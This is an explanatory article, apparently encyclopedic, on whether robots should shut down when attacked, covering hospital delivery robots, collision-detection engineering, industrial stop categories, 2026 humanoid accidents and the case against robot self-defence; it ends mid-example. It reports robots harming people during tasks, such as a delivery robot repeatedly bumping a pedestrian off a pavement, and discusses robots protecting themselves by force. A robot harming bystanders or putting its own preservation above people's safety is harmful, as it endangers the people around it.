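# Robots that shut down when attacked: whether this is a sound safety design

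## What does it mean for a robot to shut down when attacked?

People sometimes kick, shove, block or insult the robots that work among them, and the builders of these robots have to decide how they should respond. One simple rule is that the robot shuts down when attacked. It stops moving, perhaps cuts its own power, and stays that way until somebody restarts it. The rule is appealing because a machine without power cannot hit anyone. But it also affects people other than the attacker, and "shut down" can mean several things that engineers distinguish.

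A wheeled hospital robot might be taking medicine in a locked drawer from the pharmacy to a ward when a man kicks it halfway along a corridor. A patient at the far end is waiting for the dose.

The scene is hypothetical, but most of its elements have occurred in real hospitals. *Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) draws on ethnographic fieldwork at a hospital with an autonomous delivery robot. According to Scienceline's *Artificial (emotional) intelligence* (2013), Forlizzi saw caregivers in a cancer ward kick and curse at a transport robot, while the maternity ward decorated the same machine and sang to it. A blog post that seems to cover the same fieldwork, *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, identifies the robot as Aethon's TUG, which carried drugs between wards. It quotes a member of the nursing staff who threatened to kick the TUG in the camera if it announced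 its arrival once more during a phone call.

Newer machines carry more. Moxi, a hospital robot from Diligent Robotics, can carry narcotics and children's chemotherapy drugs, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication, which also reports that the company had placed it in more than 25 US hospitals by 2026. Moxi weighs 300 pounds (136 kg), according to Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*.

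### Seven responses to one kick

The robot can carry on after the kick. This is the best outcome for the patient, provided the kick broke nothing. But a robot as heavy as a Moxi would keep rolling with the man's leg in front of it, and people nearby would have to trust it to steer round them despite any damage. Staff may resent it too. According to the blog post, one complaint about the TUG was that it "just barrels right on" where a person would have stood aside.

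The robot can stop and wait with its power on, then set off again when the way is clear. The attacker no longer faces a moving robot, but he has learned that a kick stops it. Bystanders have to walk around it, though staff can still order it out of the way. The robot stays within reach of another kick, and the patient is delayed for as long as the encounter lasts.

Withdrawal means moving away from a person, or ceasing to interact with them, without using force. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes a trial in an Osaka shopping complex where a robot asked people in its path to step aside and, if they did not, moved off in the opposite direction. Groups of unsupervised children still blocked it, and some hit and kicked it. The researchers then wrote software that steered the robot away from people under 1.4 metres tall and towards crowds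 or taller people, so that an adult could step in. Our hospital robot might likewise back away towards the nurses' station. That would take it out of the man's reach and put it near witnesses, but it would also drive past people at a tense moment and arrive late. Withdrawal does not always calm things down. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025) describes a talking robot in a cathedral that ended a conversation because a group kept straying off topic. One of the group answered with a sexist insult, and the paper treats the episode as verbal abuse.

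A robot that switches off, rather than just stopping, cuts power to its motors and, in a full shutdown, to its computer, sensors and radio as well. It can then no longer hurt the man under its own power. But it is also a heavy object in a corridor where beds need to pass, and it cannot move out of their way. The patient is probably worst off, because a robot with no radio cannot report that it has stopped. Diligent puts the average Moxi task at 20 to 26 minutes, according to The Robot Report, so a nurse might wait nearly half an hour before wondering where the medicine is. Hospital software that raises an alarm whenever a robot loses contact would fix much of this, but the design would then depend on a system outside the robot that stays on.

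Calling for help can accompany any of the other responses. A message to the ward brings somebody who can fetch the medicine by hand. A spoken plea reaches anyone in earshot, including the attacker, but it doesn't always work. *Too good to be true* (2024) reports that when a Nao robot offering people gifts asked them to stop stealing from it and touching it, some did, but others laughed and continued, sometimes until the experimenter intervened. At a hotel in Jiangsu, China, a drunken guest kicked over a delivery robot in a corridor, and its loudspeaker repeated "please help me" until staff stood it upright and it went on with its delivery, according to World Journal's *江蘇酒店送餐機器人正要進電梯 男一腳踹翻 這下賠慘了*. The story seems embellished, but staff reportedly found the wheels still spinning, so the robot had called for help without stopping.

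Resistance can take many forms, some riskier to people than others. A lock that holds when the man tugs at the drawer is a form of resistance that hurts nobody, and a hospital would almost certainly want it if the drawer contains narcotics. Braking the wheels so that he cannot drag the robot away protects the machine and its cargo at small risk to him, but the delivery still has to wait. Pushing through a man who is standing in the way might get the medicine to the patient sooner, but it uses force against him and can also hurt bystanders.

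The last possibility is retaliation, in which a robot uses force against a person because that person attacked it. This could injure the man, the people beside him, or someone the software mistakes for an attacker, such as a patient who stumbled into the robot with a walking frame. The robot might avoid further damage, but the medicine would get no closer to the ward. Whether some emergency could justify force is a larger moral and legal question, but the hospital example includes no obvious emergency of that kind.

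### Stopped, unpowered and safe

The terms for classifying these responses come largely from machine safety. *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), also known as ISO 13482, is the International Organization for Standardization's safety standard for non-medical personal care robots. ISO last reviewed and confirmed that edition in 2020 and lists it as current. It covers "mobile servant robots" that handle objects for people but excludes robots that are medical devices, so a hospital cart is a borderline case. The standard's concepts apply to the cart whether or not it falls within that scope.

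ISO defines a safe state as a condition in which the robot "does not present an impending hazard", where a hazard is a potential source of harm. In everyday engineering terms, the machine poses an acceptably low risk. The definition does not require the robot to be powered off or stationary.

A robot can be stopped, or even unpowered, without being safe. The hospital robot may have stopped with a wheel on the man's foot, or across the doors of a lift that a resuscitation team needs. *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first* (The Business Times, 2026) notes that delivery robots have blocked ambulances on American streets. Cutting the power would not free the man's foot, and it would disable the motor that could roll the wheel off. On a sloping corridor, an unpowered robot can even start moving if nothing holds its wheels, and a two-legged robot that loses power in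 mid-step is likely to fall on whoever is next to it. A robot can also be safe while powered and moving, for example when it creeps clear of a fire door slowly enough to hurt nobody.

A person triggers an emergency stop by hand to avert danger, while the robot's own safety system triggers a protective stop, for example on unexpected contact. ISO defines a protective stop as an orderly end to motion and doesn't mention power, although machinery standards also classify stops by whether and when the power goes off. ISO's examples of protective responses when a person enters the robot's safeguarded space include stopping, changing course, slowing down and limiting force.

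Engineers call a machine fail-safe if a fault or interruption brings it to its safe state. For example, spring-loaded brakes that need electricity to stay open will close when the power fails. A fail-operational machine keeps an essential function running after a fault. An aircraft's flight controls have to work this way because an aircraft at altitude has no safe state to switch to. A single robot can combine both principles. In the hospital corridor, the robot's brakes could close while a small separate battery keeps its radio and drawer lock working.

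Both terms concern faults and interruptions, though, and a kick need not cause a fault. Shutting down a robot that still works treats an attack as if it were a breakdown. This may be wise, since a blow can do damage that the robot's sensors miss, but it needs its own justification. The idea of a safe state is also incomplete for a delivery robot, because the definition covers only the hazard that the machine presents. A robot parked against a wall with undelivered chemotherapy in its drawer presents hardly any hazard, but the patient waiting for the drug may still come to harm.

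### What counts as robot abuse

*Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines robot abuse as actions by users against robots that resemble aggression between humans. The paper counts verbal harassment, physical blows and deliberate destruction as abuse, and notes that the robot has often done nothing to threaten or provoke the user. The comparison with human aggression works well for a kick, but less well when somebody covers a robot's camera to see what happens or stands in its way for fun. A broader definition, covering any deliberate physical or verbal mistreatment of a robot by a person or deliberate obstruction of its work, suits the safety problem better. A nurse who accidentally bumps a hospital robot with a trolley has not abused it, even if the bump is as forceful as a deliberate blow.

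People mistreat robots in more ways than the word "attack" suggests. *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* separates direct physical attacks, made with the body or a handheld tool, from indirect ones, such as throwing an object. It also counts as physical attacks putting the robot in a compromising position, by making it fall or overloading it until it malfunctions. Verbal attacks include mockery and threats. Another category, objectifying, covers a general disregard for the robot as an agent, not necessarily with any wish to harm it. A rule that shuts the robot down on a hard impact would catch a kick and perhaps a thrown bottle, but not a bag hung over the camera.

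Reported motives vary just as much. Forlizzi attributed the behaviour in the cancer ward to caregivers projecting the stress of their surroundings onto the robot. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Of Course Citizens Should Be Allowed to Kick Robots*, her co-author Bilge Mutlu attributes much of the interference to curiosity, saying that people want to explore the machines but do not know how. The Osaka researchers interviewed children who had abused their robot, and most had been curious about its reactions or had enjoyed the abuse. According to IEEE Spectrum, 74 percent described the robot as human-like and half believed that their behaviour was stressful or painful for it. Only 23 children gave usable interviews, so the percentages are rough, but they are evidence against the idea that people hit robots simply because they see them as objects.

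Some people also attack robots out of suspicion. During a trial of robotic rubbish bins, a man heard another pedestrian say they loved the robots, then walked over and pulled one to the ground. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025) infers from his language and behaviour that he connected the bins with surveillance. Some people who attack delivery robots present it as a protest against AI.

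*Improving the acceptability of social robots* argues that abusing a robot matters even if the robot feels nothing, because people who witness bullying at work or school suffer for it, and people judge the abuse of a robot to be as immoral as the abuse of a human. This argument extrapolates from human victims, but there is more direct evidence that onlookers react to robot abuse. Yang and colleagues showed 201 people one of three short videos of people abusing a robot. Self-reported anger averaged 4.19 for a two-legged robot, 4.12 for a humanoid and 3.04 for a six-legged "spider". A box on wheels would presumably provoke a level of anger closer to that for the spider. Watching a clip at home is also very different from standing in a hospital corridor with an angry man.

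### Two claims and four tests

A robot's duty not to retaliate does not imply that it should shut down when attacked. A ban on retaliation rules out striking back, and perhaps the rougher kinds of resistance, but the hospital robot could still carry on, wait, back away, call the ward or keep its drawer locked. The shutdown claim is that the robot should shut down by default rather than do any of these. Someone can consistently hold that no robot should ever hit a person and that this robot should retreat to the nurses' station with its radio on.

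Connecting the claims requires an extra premise, that shutting down is the only dependable way to rule out retaliation. The premise has some support. A robot that stays powered after a kick depends on software to tell an attacker from a bystander and a retreat from a charge, and software sometimes gets these wrong, a risk that cutting the power removes. But a designer can also cap the speed and force of the motors so that even a bad decision does little damage, and a robot with no arm and a weak drive has little to retaliate with anyway. The premise therefore has to be argued separately for each machine. Even where it holds, it shows only that a shutdown prevents retaliation, not what else the shutdown does.

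Of the four tests that bear on this, the most important is injury to anyone, including the man who kicked the robot, the bystander, the patient with the walking frame, and the porter who has to lift the robot afterwards. A shutdown protects people well if the main danger was the robot's motion, but poorly if it was the robot's weight or position. ISO warned in its standard that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for collisions existed at the time.

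Shutting down may also affect whether the abuse continues. An attacker might get bored when the robot stops responding, or he might get the result he wanted. The effect could well differ between a curious child and a nurse at the end of a bad shift.

Unfinished work mainly affects people who had no part in the incident. In the corridor example, it affects the patient first, then the other wards. CBS News reported in 2026 that Cedars-Sinai, a 900-bed hospital in Los Angeles, uses three Moxi robots, so if one shuts down, the hospital is without a third of its fleet until a technician arrives. Late linen hardly matters but a late dose might, so the robot's response to a kick could reasonably depend on what it is carrying.

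The remaining test is whether anyone can verify the behaviour, which for ISO means objective evidence that the robot fulfils its specified requirements. The crude rule is easier to verify. A laboratory can check "Cut drive power within a fixed time of any blow above a given force" with a pendulum and a stopwatch. The outcome of "Withdraw towards the nearest person who is likely to help" depends on who is nearby, so a tester would have to vary the people present as well as the kicks.

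## How does a robot sense a blow and stop?

A rule such as "cut drive power after any hard blow" only works if the robot can tell that somebody has hit it. Engineers took up this problem because they worried about robot arms running into factory workers. Their methods also apply when a person hits the robot, because a collision pushes equally hard on both, whichever was moving.

In *Robot Collisions*, Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017) split the handling of a contact into seven phases. The robot first tries to avoid the contact. If that fails, it detects the collision, locates it on its body, estimates the strength and direction of the force, classifies the contact, reacts, and then decides whether to resume work. They argue that avoidance can't be guaranteed because people generally move about ten times faster than a typical robot with high gear ratios.

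### Sensing the contact

The motor itself is often the cheapest contact sensor. An electric motor draws current in proportion to the torque (turning force) it produces, so a sudden jump in current can mean that something is in the way. Friction in the motor and gears hides part of the push, which makes this signal less accurate. A torque sensor in the joint, on the far side of the gearbox, avoids most of that friction but adds cost.

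A bumper is a sprung strip with a switch behind it. It works well at shin height on a wheeled base but doesn't detect kicks that land above it. Pressure-sensitive skin can cover the whole body and directly measures where contact occurs, although Haddadin and colleagues consider it more practical and reliable to manage without extra touch sensors. Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, detect jolts to the whole machine. But the software can mistake the jolt of a cart rolling over the metal strip at a lift door for a blow.

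Each sensor misses some forces. A force that cannot turn any joint does not change the joint torques. For example, if someone shoves a hospital cart sideways and its wheels only roll forwards, the shove may hardly affect the wheel motors, so the cart would need a bumper or an inertial sensor to detect it.

### Comparing the measured torque with the expected torque

A torque reading means little by itself, since an arm also needs torque to hold itself up and to speed up. The controller therefore uses a model to calculate how much torque the current motion should take with nobody touching the arm, and treats any difference from the measured torque as coming from outside.

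The obvious calculation takes the arm's acceleration, works out the torque needed to produce it, and subtracts the torque that the motors supplied. But most robots measure only the positions of their joints. Getting acceleration from position means differentiating twice, which magnifies every small measurement error. De Luca, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2006), in *Collision detection and safe reaction with the DLR-III lightweight manipulator arm*, presented detection methods based on the arm's energy and momentum, using only its built-in sensors. The momentum version, as the 2017 survey gives it, computes a quantity called the residual:

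r(t) = K [ p(t) − p(0) − ∫₀ᵗ (τₘ − β + r) ds ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- r is the residual, with one number for each joint, in units of torque.
- K is the gain, a positive number for each joint that sets how quickly the residual responds.
- p(t) is the arm's momentum at time t, and p(0) is its momentum when the calculation began. Momentum here is M(q)q̇, where q stands for the joint positions, q̇ for the joint speeds, and M for the arm's inertia, which depends on its posture (an outstretched arm is harder to swing).
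- τₘ is the torque from the motors, which the controller calculates from their currents.
- β collects the effects of gravity and of the arm's own motion. In full it is g(q) − Cᵀ(q, q̇)q̇, where g is the gravity term, C describes the centrifugal and Coriolis effects that arise when linked parts move together, and the raised T marks a transposed matrix.
- The integral sign adds up everything in the round brackets from the start to the present moment, with s as the running time.

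The term in square brackets is the difference between the arm's actual momentum and the momentum the model predicts. If the model is perfect and nobody touches the arm, the two are equal and r stays at zero. A push changes the momentum in a way that the motors, gravity and the arm's motion don't explain, so r moves away from zero. Because r also appears inside the integral, it settles at the size of the push instead of growing for as long as the push lasts.

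With an exact model and no friction, the equation reduces to ṙ = K(τₑₓₜ − r), where ṙ is the rate at which the residual changes and τₑₓₜ is the external torque. The residual therefore follows the external torque with a typical delay of 1/K. If somebody presses on the forearm with 25 newtons, 40 cm from the elbow, the external torque at the elbow is 10 newton metres. With K at 50 per second, the residual reaches 5 newton metres after about 14 milliseconds and 9 after about 46. A larger K would shorten the delay but let more sensor noise through.

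The residuals also show which segment was pushed. A push on the third segment of a seven-segment arm changes the first three residuals and leaves the other four at zero. The residuals work even when the arm is still, which helps against abuse because a stationary robot is easy to hit. The energy-based method can miss a sharp blow to a resting arm, because a force transfers no power until something moves.

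Collisions are harder to detect on a robot's legs because the ground pushes on them at every step. *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator* (2022) starts from the same momentum calculation, then tries to separate the force of a collision from all the other disturbances in the estimate. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) notes that a contact in a plane has three unknowns, two components of force and a position, but a limb with two joints supplies only two torque readings, so many different blows could produce the same readings.

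### Setting the threshold

In practice, the residual does not stay at zero even when nothing hits the robot, because sensors are noisy, the model is never exact, and friction changes with load and temperature. The controller therefore treats the residual as a sign of collision only when it passes a threshold.

Haddadin and colleagues' survey describes a simple way to choose the threshold for detecting a collision. Engineers run the robot through a suitable range of movements for long enough with nobody touching it, record the largest residual in each joint, and add a small safety margin. This keeps false alarms rare, but the robot can miss light contacts and react late to soft ones.

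Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2008), in *Collision Detection and Reaction*, first set the collision threshold at 10 percent of each joint's maximum torque on a lightweight arm from DLR, the German Aerospace Center. They halved it by filtering out slow changes, because errors in the model mostly vary slowly while impacts are abrupt. This filter also removes the signal from someone leaning steadily on the arm, so the slower estimate has to run alongside it.

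Even a tiny error rate can cause many needless stops. A controller that checks for collisions 1,000 times a second, ten hours a day, makes 36 million checks a day. If one in a million went wrong, the robot would raise 36 false alarms. Real errors come in clusters, so there would be fewer separate stops, but even a handful a day would tempt a hospital to turn the sensitivity down. The robot might then fail to detect contact with a frail patient's hand. Changing loads make the threshold harder to set, because a cart that leaves the pharmacy empty and comes back full of linen no longer matches the controller's model. Unless the robot can weigh its cargo, the threshold has to be high enough to allow for the difference.

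For a slow, stable cart, it seems right to accept some needless stops to miss fewer contacts. The tradeoff is different for a machine that is dangerous to stop.

### Force without intent

In a hospital corridor, a man might kick a robot cart, a patient might stumble into it with a walking frame, or a nurse might heave on it because it has trapped somebody's foot. All three produce a sudden force on the robot's body, perhaps at the same height and of similar strength. The residual can show the force's strength, direction and approximate location, but not its cause.

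The 2008 work on the DLR arm sorted contacts by force. A moderate push counted as someone working with the robot, and a hard one as an accidental collision. This is sensible in a laboratory, where nobody wants to harm the robot. But if a robot cart in a corridor used the same rule, it would treat both a kick and a forceful rescue as accidental collisions, and it would treat a teenager leaning gently on it to block its way as someone working with it.

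Researchers classify contacts as "intentional" or "accidental". In the 2017 survey, an intentional contact may show that the person wants to start working with the robot physically. Software built on that assumption could treat a deliberate kick as a request to work together.

Even purely mechanical distinctions are hard to make reliably. In *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), Mohammad, Schappler and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell whether their robot had bumped into something or was squeezing it between two of its links. The network was right 80 percent of the time. Bumping and squeezing at least differ in where the forces act, while a kick and a stumble can exert the same forces in the same place.

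Cameras and microphones would add evidence about intent, but a decision based on that evidence would be much harder to verify. A robot that only stops doesn't need to judge intent, because neither the attacker nor the patient with the walking frame is worse off if it mistakes one for the other. A robot that answered force with force would have to tell them apart. Stopping can still hinder the nurse, because locked wheels make the robot harder for her to move.

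### What the motors and brakes do

Robot makers provide two ways to stop the machine once the controller has detected a collision. A person triggers the emergency stop, and the safety system triggers the protective stop. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* explains that a safety-rated presence sensor can also trigger a protective stop, so the robot can begin stopping before contact.

Emergency stops and protective stops differ most in how the robot recovers. According to another ABB manual, an emergency stop overrides all other controls, disconnects all power except the circuits for releasing the brakes manually, and lasts until somebody resets it by hand. A protective stop disconnects only the motors, and according to an ABB manual for an older controller, recovery only requires restoring their power. A robot that people kick often would therefore lose a few seconds per kick with a protective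 stop, but would need a visit from a technician each time with an emergency stop.

Either kind of stop can bring the machine to rest in more than one way. IEC 60204-1, an electrical safety standard for machinery, defines three stop categories. The table shows how they work on a typical robot arm, based on manuals from Universal Robots and Doosan Robotics.

| Stop category | Motors | Brakes | Result |
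|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lose power at once | Clamp while the joints are still moving | The arm may leave its planned path |
| 1 | Slow the joints, then lose power | Clamp once the arm is still | The arm stays on its path and ends up unpowered |
| 2 | Slow the joints, then hold them in place | Not needed unless the stop fails | The arm stays powered while the safety system checks that it does not move |

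A category 0 stop depends on the fewest parts working. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* puts its chance of a dangerous failure at about one-sixteenth that of the company's category 1 stop, which slows the arm under control. But a category 0 stop is also the least orderly. Universal Robots' *Glossary* calls it an uncontrolled stop in which each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm can swing off its path towards someone who was standing clear of it. Doosan designed its brakes to hold a still arm rather than to slow a moving one, and it recommends category 1 where possible because frequent hard stops wear the brakes out. If the controlled slowdown fails, the Doosan arm falls back to category 0. On some ABB robots, the motors also help to slow the arm during a category 0 stop by working as generators, which turn its motion into electricity.

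Manufacturers disagree about whether to use category 2 stops in the event of danger. *Stop Category*, from the industrial sensor maker wenglor, rules this out and reserves them for changes of operating mode, but Doosan lists two among its safety functions, one specifically for collisions. The disagreement matters because a category 2 stop keeps the motors available, and a robot may need them to let go of someone.

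### How far the robot travels before it stops

A robot moving at speed v travels a distance of v × t during its reaction time t, then v²/2a while braking at a steady deceleration a. If a delivery robot moving at 1.4 m/s, a normal walking pace, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 m/s², it travels 1.4 × 0.1 = 0.14 m before braking and 1.4² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.49 m while braking, for a total of 0.63 m.

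At walking pace, a robot needs 0.63 m to stop, but its bumper gives way by only a few centimetres. If the bumper is its first warning, the robot will push a person's leg for more than half a metre. It therefore has to detect people at least 0.63 m ahead. Faster electronics would help only a little, because braking takes up 0.49 m of that distance. Lowering the speed helps far more, since braking distance grows with the square of speed. The total stopping distance is 0.19 m at 0.7 m/s and about 5 cm at 0.3 m/s.

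If someone kicks the robot from behind, it still rolls the same 0.63 m forwards after it detects the blow, towards anyone in front of it.

### Locking, going limp and backing away

How a robot should react to contact depends on whether the person can get away. The 2008 experiments compared several reactions on the DLR arm, which weighs 14 kg and has a torque sensor in each of its seven joints. The arm struck a spring-loaded sled, built to imitate a human arm, at 0.4 m/s. In different runs, the robot kept moving, locked in place, went limp, or moved away from the force. When it went limp, the motors still supplied just enough torque to cancel gravity, so the robot neither fell nor resisted a push.

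None of the reactions reduced the first spike of force, which was over in less than 25 milliseconds. Afterwards, an arm that locked or moved away broke contact quickly and was displaced by only 10 to 12 mm, but the sled sprang back and hit it again. An arm that went limp drifted further, and the force faded to zero in under 400 milliseconds. Haddadin and colleagues recommended that the arm first move away from the force and then go limp.

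They also tested the arm on a relaxed person who couldn't see it coming. In chest impacts at 0.7 m/s, the controller detected the collision after about 14 milliseconds. Whether the arm then locked or went limp, the force stayed below about 75 newtons and disappeared within 100 milliseconds. Without a reaction, the force would have exceeded 150 newtons, the limit proposed in the industrial robot standard of the time.

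These results make the locked arm look safer than it is, because the person's chest was free to move. The impact pushed the person backwards, out of contact with the stopped arm. A wall behind them would have prevented that movement.

A locked arm can keep a person pinned. Suppose an arm presses somebody's hand against a table and the controller orders it to hold its position. The arm stops moving but keeps squeezing, and if the person pushes back, the motors push harder to keep the arm in place. Cutting the power doesn't free the hand either, because the brakes then grip the joints. Somebody has to release the brakes or drive the arm away. ABB's emergency stop leaves the brake-release circuits powered, so someone can still release the brakes, but an arm with open brakes can sag under its own weight and needs someone to support it.

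In a crash test from the same work, the arm pressed against a dummy's head at only 0.2 m/s, bending its neck. After the brief impact, the force on the neck kept growing as long as the arm continued to push. When the arm detected the contact and went limp, the force dropped.

Robots can also back off along the path they have just travelled. In one version, the controller adjusts how fast the robot follows its planned path according to how hard someone pushes against the direction of travel. A light push slows the robot, a firmer push stops it, and a still firmer push reverses it. Backing up is usually safe because the arm has just passed through that space, though a second person may have stepped in since. The method also gives control to whoever is pushing, which suits a factory worker but would let any passer-by turn back a robot delivering medicine.

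Mohammad and colleagues addressed pinning more directly. Their robot has several legs joined to one platform and can trap a hand between the links of a leg. When it detected a collision, it retreated along the line of the force. If the software classified the contact as trapping, the platform also turned to open the gap between the links. Contact ended in under 130 milliseconds in every experiment. But the method depended on the classifier, which was 80 percent accurate, and on motors that still had power.

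In Doosan's collision stop, the arm yields to the force for a moment and then holds still under power. If it moves too far or too fast while yielding, the safety system cuts power to the motors. Yielding relieves some of the pressure without the robot having to identify the cause.

A robot can't react fast enough to soften a hard blow to a person's head. According to the 2008 work, the impact lasts only 4 to 10 milliseconds, too short for the motors to reverse and draw the energy out of the arm. Only a lighter or slower robot would make the blow milder. A humanoid also can't go limp, because it would collapse. Vorndamme, Schappler and Haddadin (2017) stress in *Collision detection, isolation and identification for humanoids* that engineers have to design the robot to keep its balance while it reacts.

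### Humanoid performance accidents in 2026

Several humanoid robots hit bystanders or disrupted events in 2026. None was under attack, but the cases are useful because they involve strong contact between people and robots running performance routines outside a laboratory.

A video that spread in March shows a dancing robot knocking over tableware at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in California. In *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*, Jacobs describes an employee trying to restrain the robot while using her phone, apparently to find the controls in its app. Two colleagues joined in, and the robot kept gesturing. LatestLY's *Robot Viral Video* reports that the three eventually dragged it away and that nobody was hurt, but notes that the story lacks official confirmation.

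According to Jacobs, the company said the robot was not malfunctioning and had only been closer to the diners than usual. If that is right, the robot normally keeps dancing even when three people are holding it. Nobody has established whether the robot could detect contact, or whether a stop button was within reach. A robot programmed to move away from any force might not have done better, since it would have pulled away from the people trying to stop it.

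The evidence for another case is weaker because it comes from two second-hand accounts. The Ukrainian site 24tv.ua, relaying the Indian broadcaster NDTV, reports that a dancing Unitree G1, a Chinese-made humanoid, hit a boy in the face at a show in China. Its operators pulled it aside at once, but it continued its programme. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, dates what seems to be the same accident to March.

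NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) describes a school sports day in Xinjiang in May where a robot tripped, fell, and then began throwing kung-fu kicks at the performers, who stepped back. If the description is accurate, the fall did not make the robot stop. A fall is among the largest jolts a humanoid can take and would be an easy trigger for a stop.

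In the best-known accident, around the beginning of June, a G1 robot doing a spinning kick at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang struck a boy in the stomach. *Robot Kicks Small Child In Stomach During Event* (Zwiezen, 2026) cites Shanghai Daily for the two best-supported facts, that the boy was not seriously hurt and that his mother said the staff were slow to react.

Accounts of what the robot did next conflict. Mint's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public demo in China* says it stumbled backwards, regained its balance and continued its routine. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, says it backed away. Libero Quotidiano's *Il robot G1 di Unitree colpisce un bimbo con un calcio rotante* (2026) says it stiffened and stopped on the spot, and guesses that a motion sensor may have been responsible. According to the subheading of Prada's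 article, engineers said the robot worked "as intended", but the article neither names them nor supports the claim.

Mint also reports that Unitree had not commented publicly on the cause. The robot's record of its joint torques and stop signals would show whether the contact triggered a stop. Video alone probably would not, because a robot recovering its balance after a kick can look much the same for a second or two as one making a protective stop.

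## Should a robot ever use force against an attacker?

It is unclear whether a September 2026 video from a shop in Saratov, Russia, shows a robot hitting back at a person. Somebody may have staged the scene. An operator may have moved the robot by remote control, in which case one person used a machine to hit another. Or the robot may have been trying to stay upright, since a humanoid can hit anyone within reach when it swings its arms and steps quickly to recover its balance. The movement was retaliation only if the software classed the person as an attacker and directed force at them for that reason. As with the Xinjiang kick, the robot's logs would be better evidence than the video.

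Designers might program a robot to use force against an attacker to deter abuse, protect expensive equipment or protect people in the robot's care.

### Force to protect the robot

One argument for letting robots use force is that it would deter attackers. *The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020) describes robots as in many ways the ideal target for abuse, because they have a subordinate position, nobody expects them to hit back, and they feel no pain. A robot that hit back would be a less appealing target. It might not need to do so often, because a few widely known early incidents could deter attacks on the whole fleet.

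But a threat deters only people who know about it and care about the consequences. The children who abused the Osaka robot were curious, and a shove would probably have encouraged them. The drunken hotel guest in Jiangsu probably wasn't weighing the risks. Even if passive robots do invite more abuse, force might not reduce it.

The available evidence on deterrence is indirect. In *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense*, Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues (2023) note that violent crime in the United States rose after states passed stand-your-ground laws, which let people use force in public without first trying to retreat. They doubt that unarmed robots would have the same effect, and the comparison is loose because those laws concern people who often carry guns. Still, this evidence does not support the idea that a greater readiness to use force reduces violence.

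The cost of a robot is a better reason to protect it than to injure someone over it. The owner can insure the robot, repair it, and use its camera footage to claim the cost from the attacker, but these remedies would not undo an injury such as a broken hip. Bartneck and Keijsers point out that a damaged robot can also endanger the next person who uses it, but inspecting it before it returns to work would deal with that risk.

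Force also comes too late to prevent the damage that triggers it, because a kick is over by the time a robot has detected it and moved an arm. The robot could only prevent another kick, which may not be coming. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) explains that US law requires a reasonable belief that physical harm is happening or about to happen, and a proportionate response. Even a person who strikes an attacker after the danger has passed isn't acting in self-defense under that standard.

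A person who fights off a mugger is protecting their body and perhaps their life, but a delivery robot has neither at stake. Zhu and colleagues stress that it is legally property, with no right to self-preservation. Cooney and colleagues mention a campaign for robot rights that included a right to self-defence. But such a right would need an argument that the robot has interests of its own, which is hard to make for a cart that carries medicine.

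Isaac Asimov also ranked the robot's survival low in his science fiction. His Third Law of Robotics, from the 1942 story "Runaround", requires a robot to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law. The First Law forbids it to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm, and the Second requires it to obey people. A robot following these laws could dodge a kick or lock its drawer, but it could not hit the kicker to save itself. It would also have to stop dodging if the kicker ordered it to stand still.

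Asimov's laws are less clear when one person attacks another. Using force on the attacker may injure a human being, while doing nothing lets the victim come to harm, and the First Law forbids both. Cooney and colleagues cite an earlier argument that Asimov intended his laws to draw attention to the problems of rigid rules. The laws make a poor specification for a real machine, but they distinguish protecting a robot from protecting a person.

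### When the attacker is defending himself

A person may sometimes have good reason to hit a robot. Zhu and colleagues imagine somebody walking home tired at night while a robot follows quietly at a constant distance. The distance is meant to be considerate, but the walker notices only that something is behind them. Then the robot speeds up to overtake. If the walker lashes out, a court might well find the fear reasonable, even though the robot was harmless. Because the robot is only property, the walker could be justified in destroying it over a fairly minor threat.

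*Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Anderson and Shumailov, describes an encounter with a food-delivery robot near the University of California, Berkeley. When Shumailov tried to pass the robot on the pavement, it suddenly accelerated and began bumping into him. He tried to avoid it, but the robot, whose screen displayed a smiling face throughout, kept bumping him until he stepped off the pavement. He had to resist the urge to defend himself.

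If the pedestrian had kicked the robot, its sensors would have registered a hard blow, and a robot programmed to respond to hard blows with force would have treated him as the attacker. To avoid that mistake, the software would have had to detect that the robot's own driving had caused the kick, but the fault that made it drive into him might also have prevented this. Simply stopping would have ended the bumping without the software having to determine what caused the kick.

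A policy of hitting back could also give people more legal grounds to hit first. If the public knew that a company's robots sometimes used force, a person could more reasonably believe that a robot approaching them quickly was about to hurt them. Zhu and colleagues recommend almost the opposite policy, in which companies announce publicly that a person's safety counts for more than the robot's in any physical conflict, even if the robot is destroyed.

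People can often calm a fight by signalling that they are backing out of it. Zhu and colleagues cite *Rowe v. United States*, in which a man kicked another man, who then came at him with a knife. The court held that the first man had regained his right to self-defence by stepping back after the kick, because people widely understand this as withdrawing. Robots have no equally familiar signal. A robot rolling backward might seem to be retreating or preparing to charge. Anderson and Shumailov suggest an agreed hand sign that would tell a robot to back off, so that people would not have to kick it.

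### How often the robot would hit the wrong person

Even a very accurate attack detector can be wrong about many of the people it flags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet of robots has 1,000,000 physical contacts with people, and 1 percent of them are attacks. The other 990,000 are innocent contacts, such as stumbles, bumps and children leaning on the robot. Suppose also that the detector correctly classifies 99 percent of the 10,000 attacks and 99 percent of the innocent contacts.

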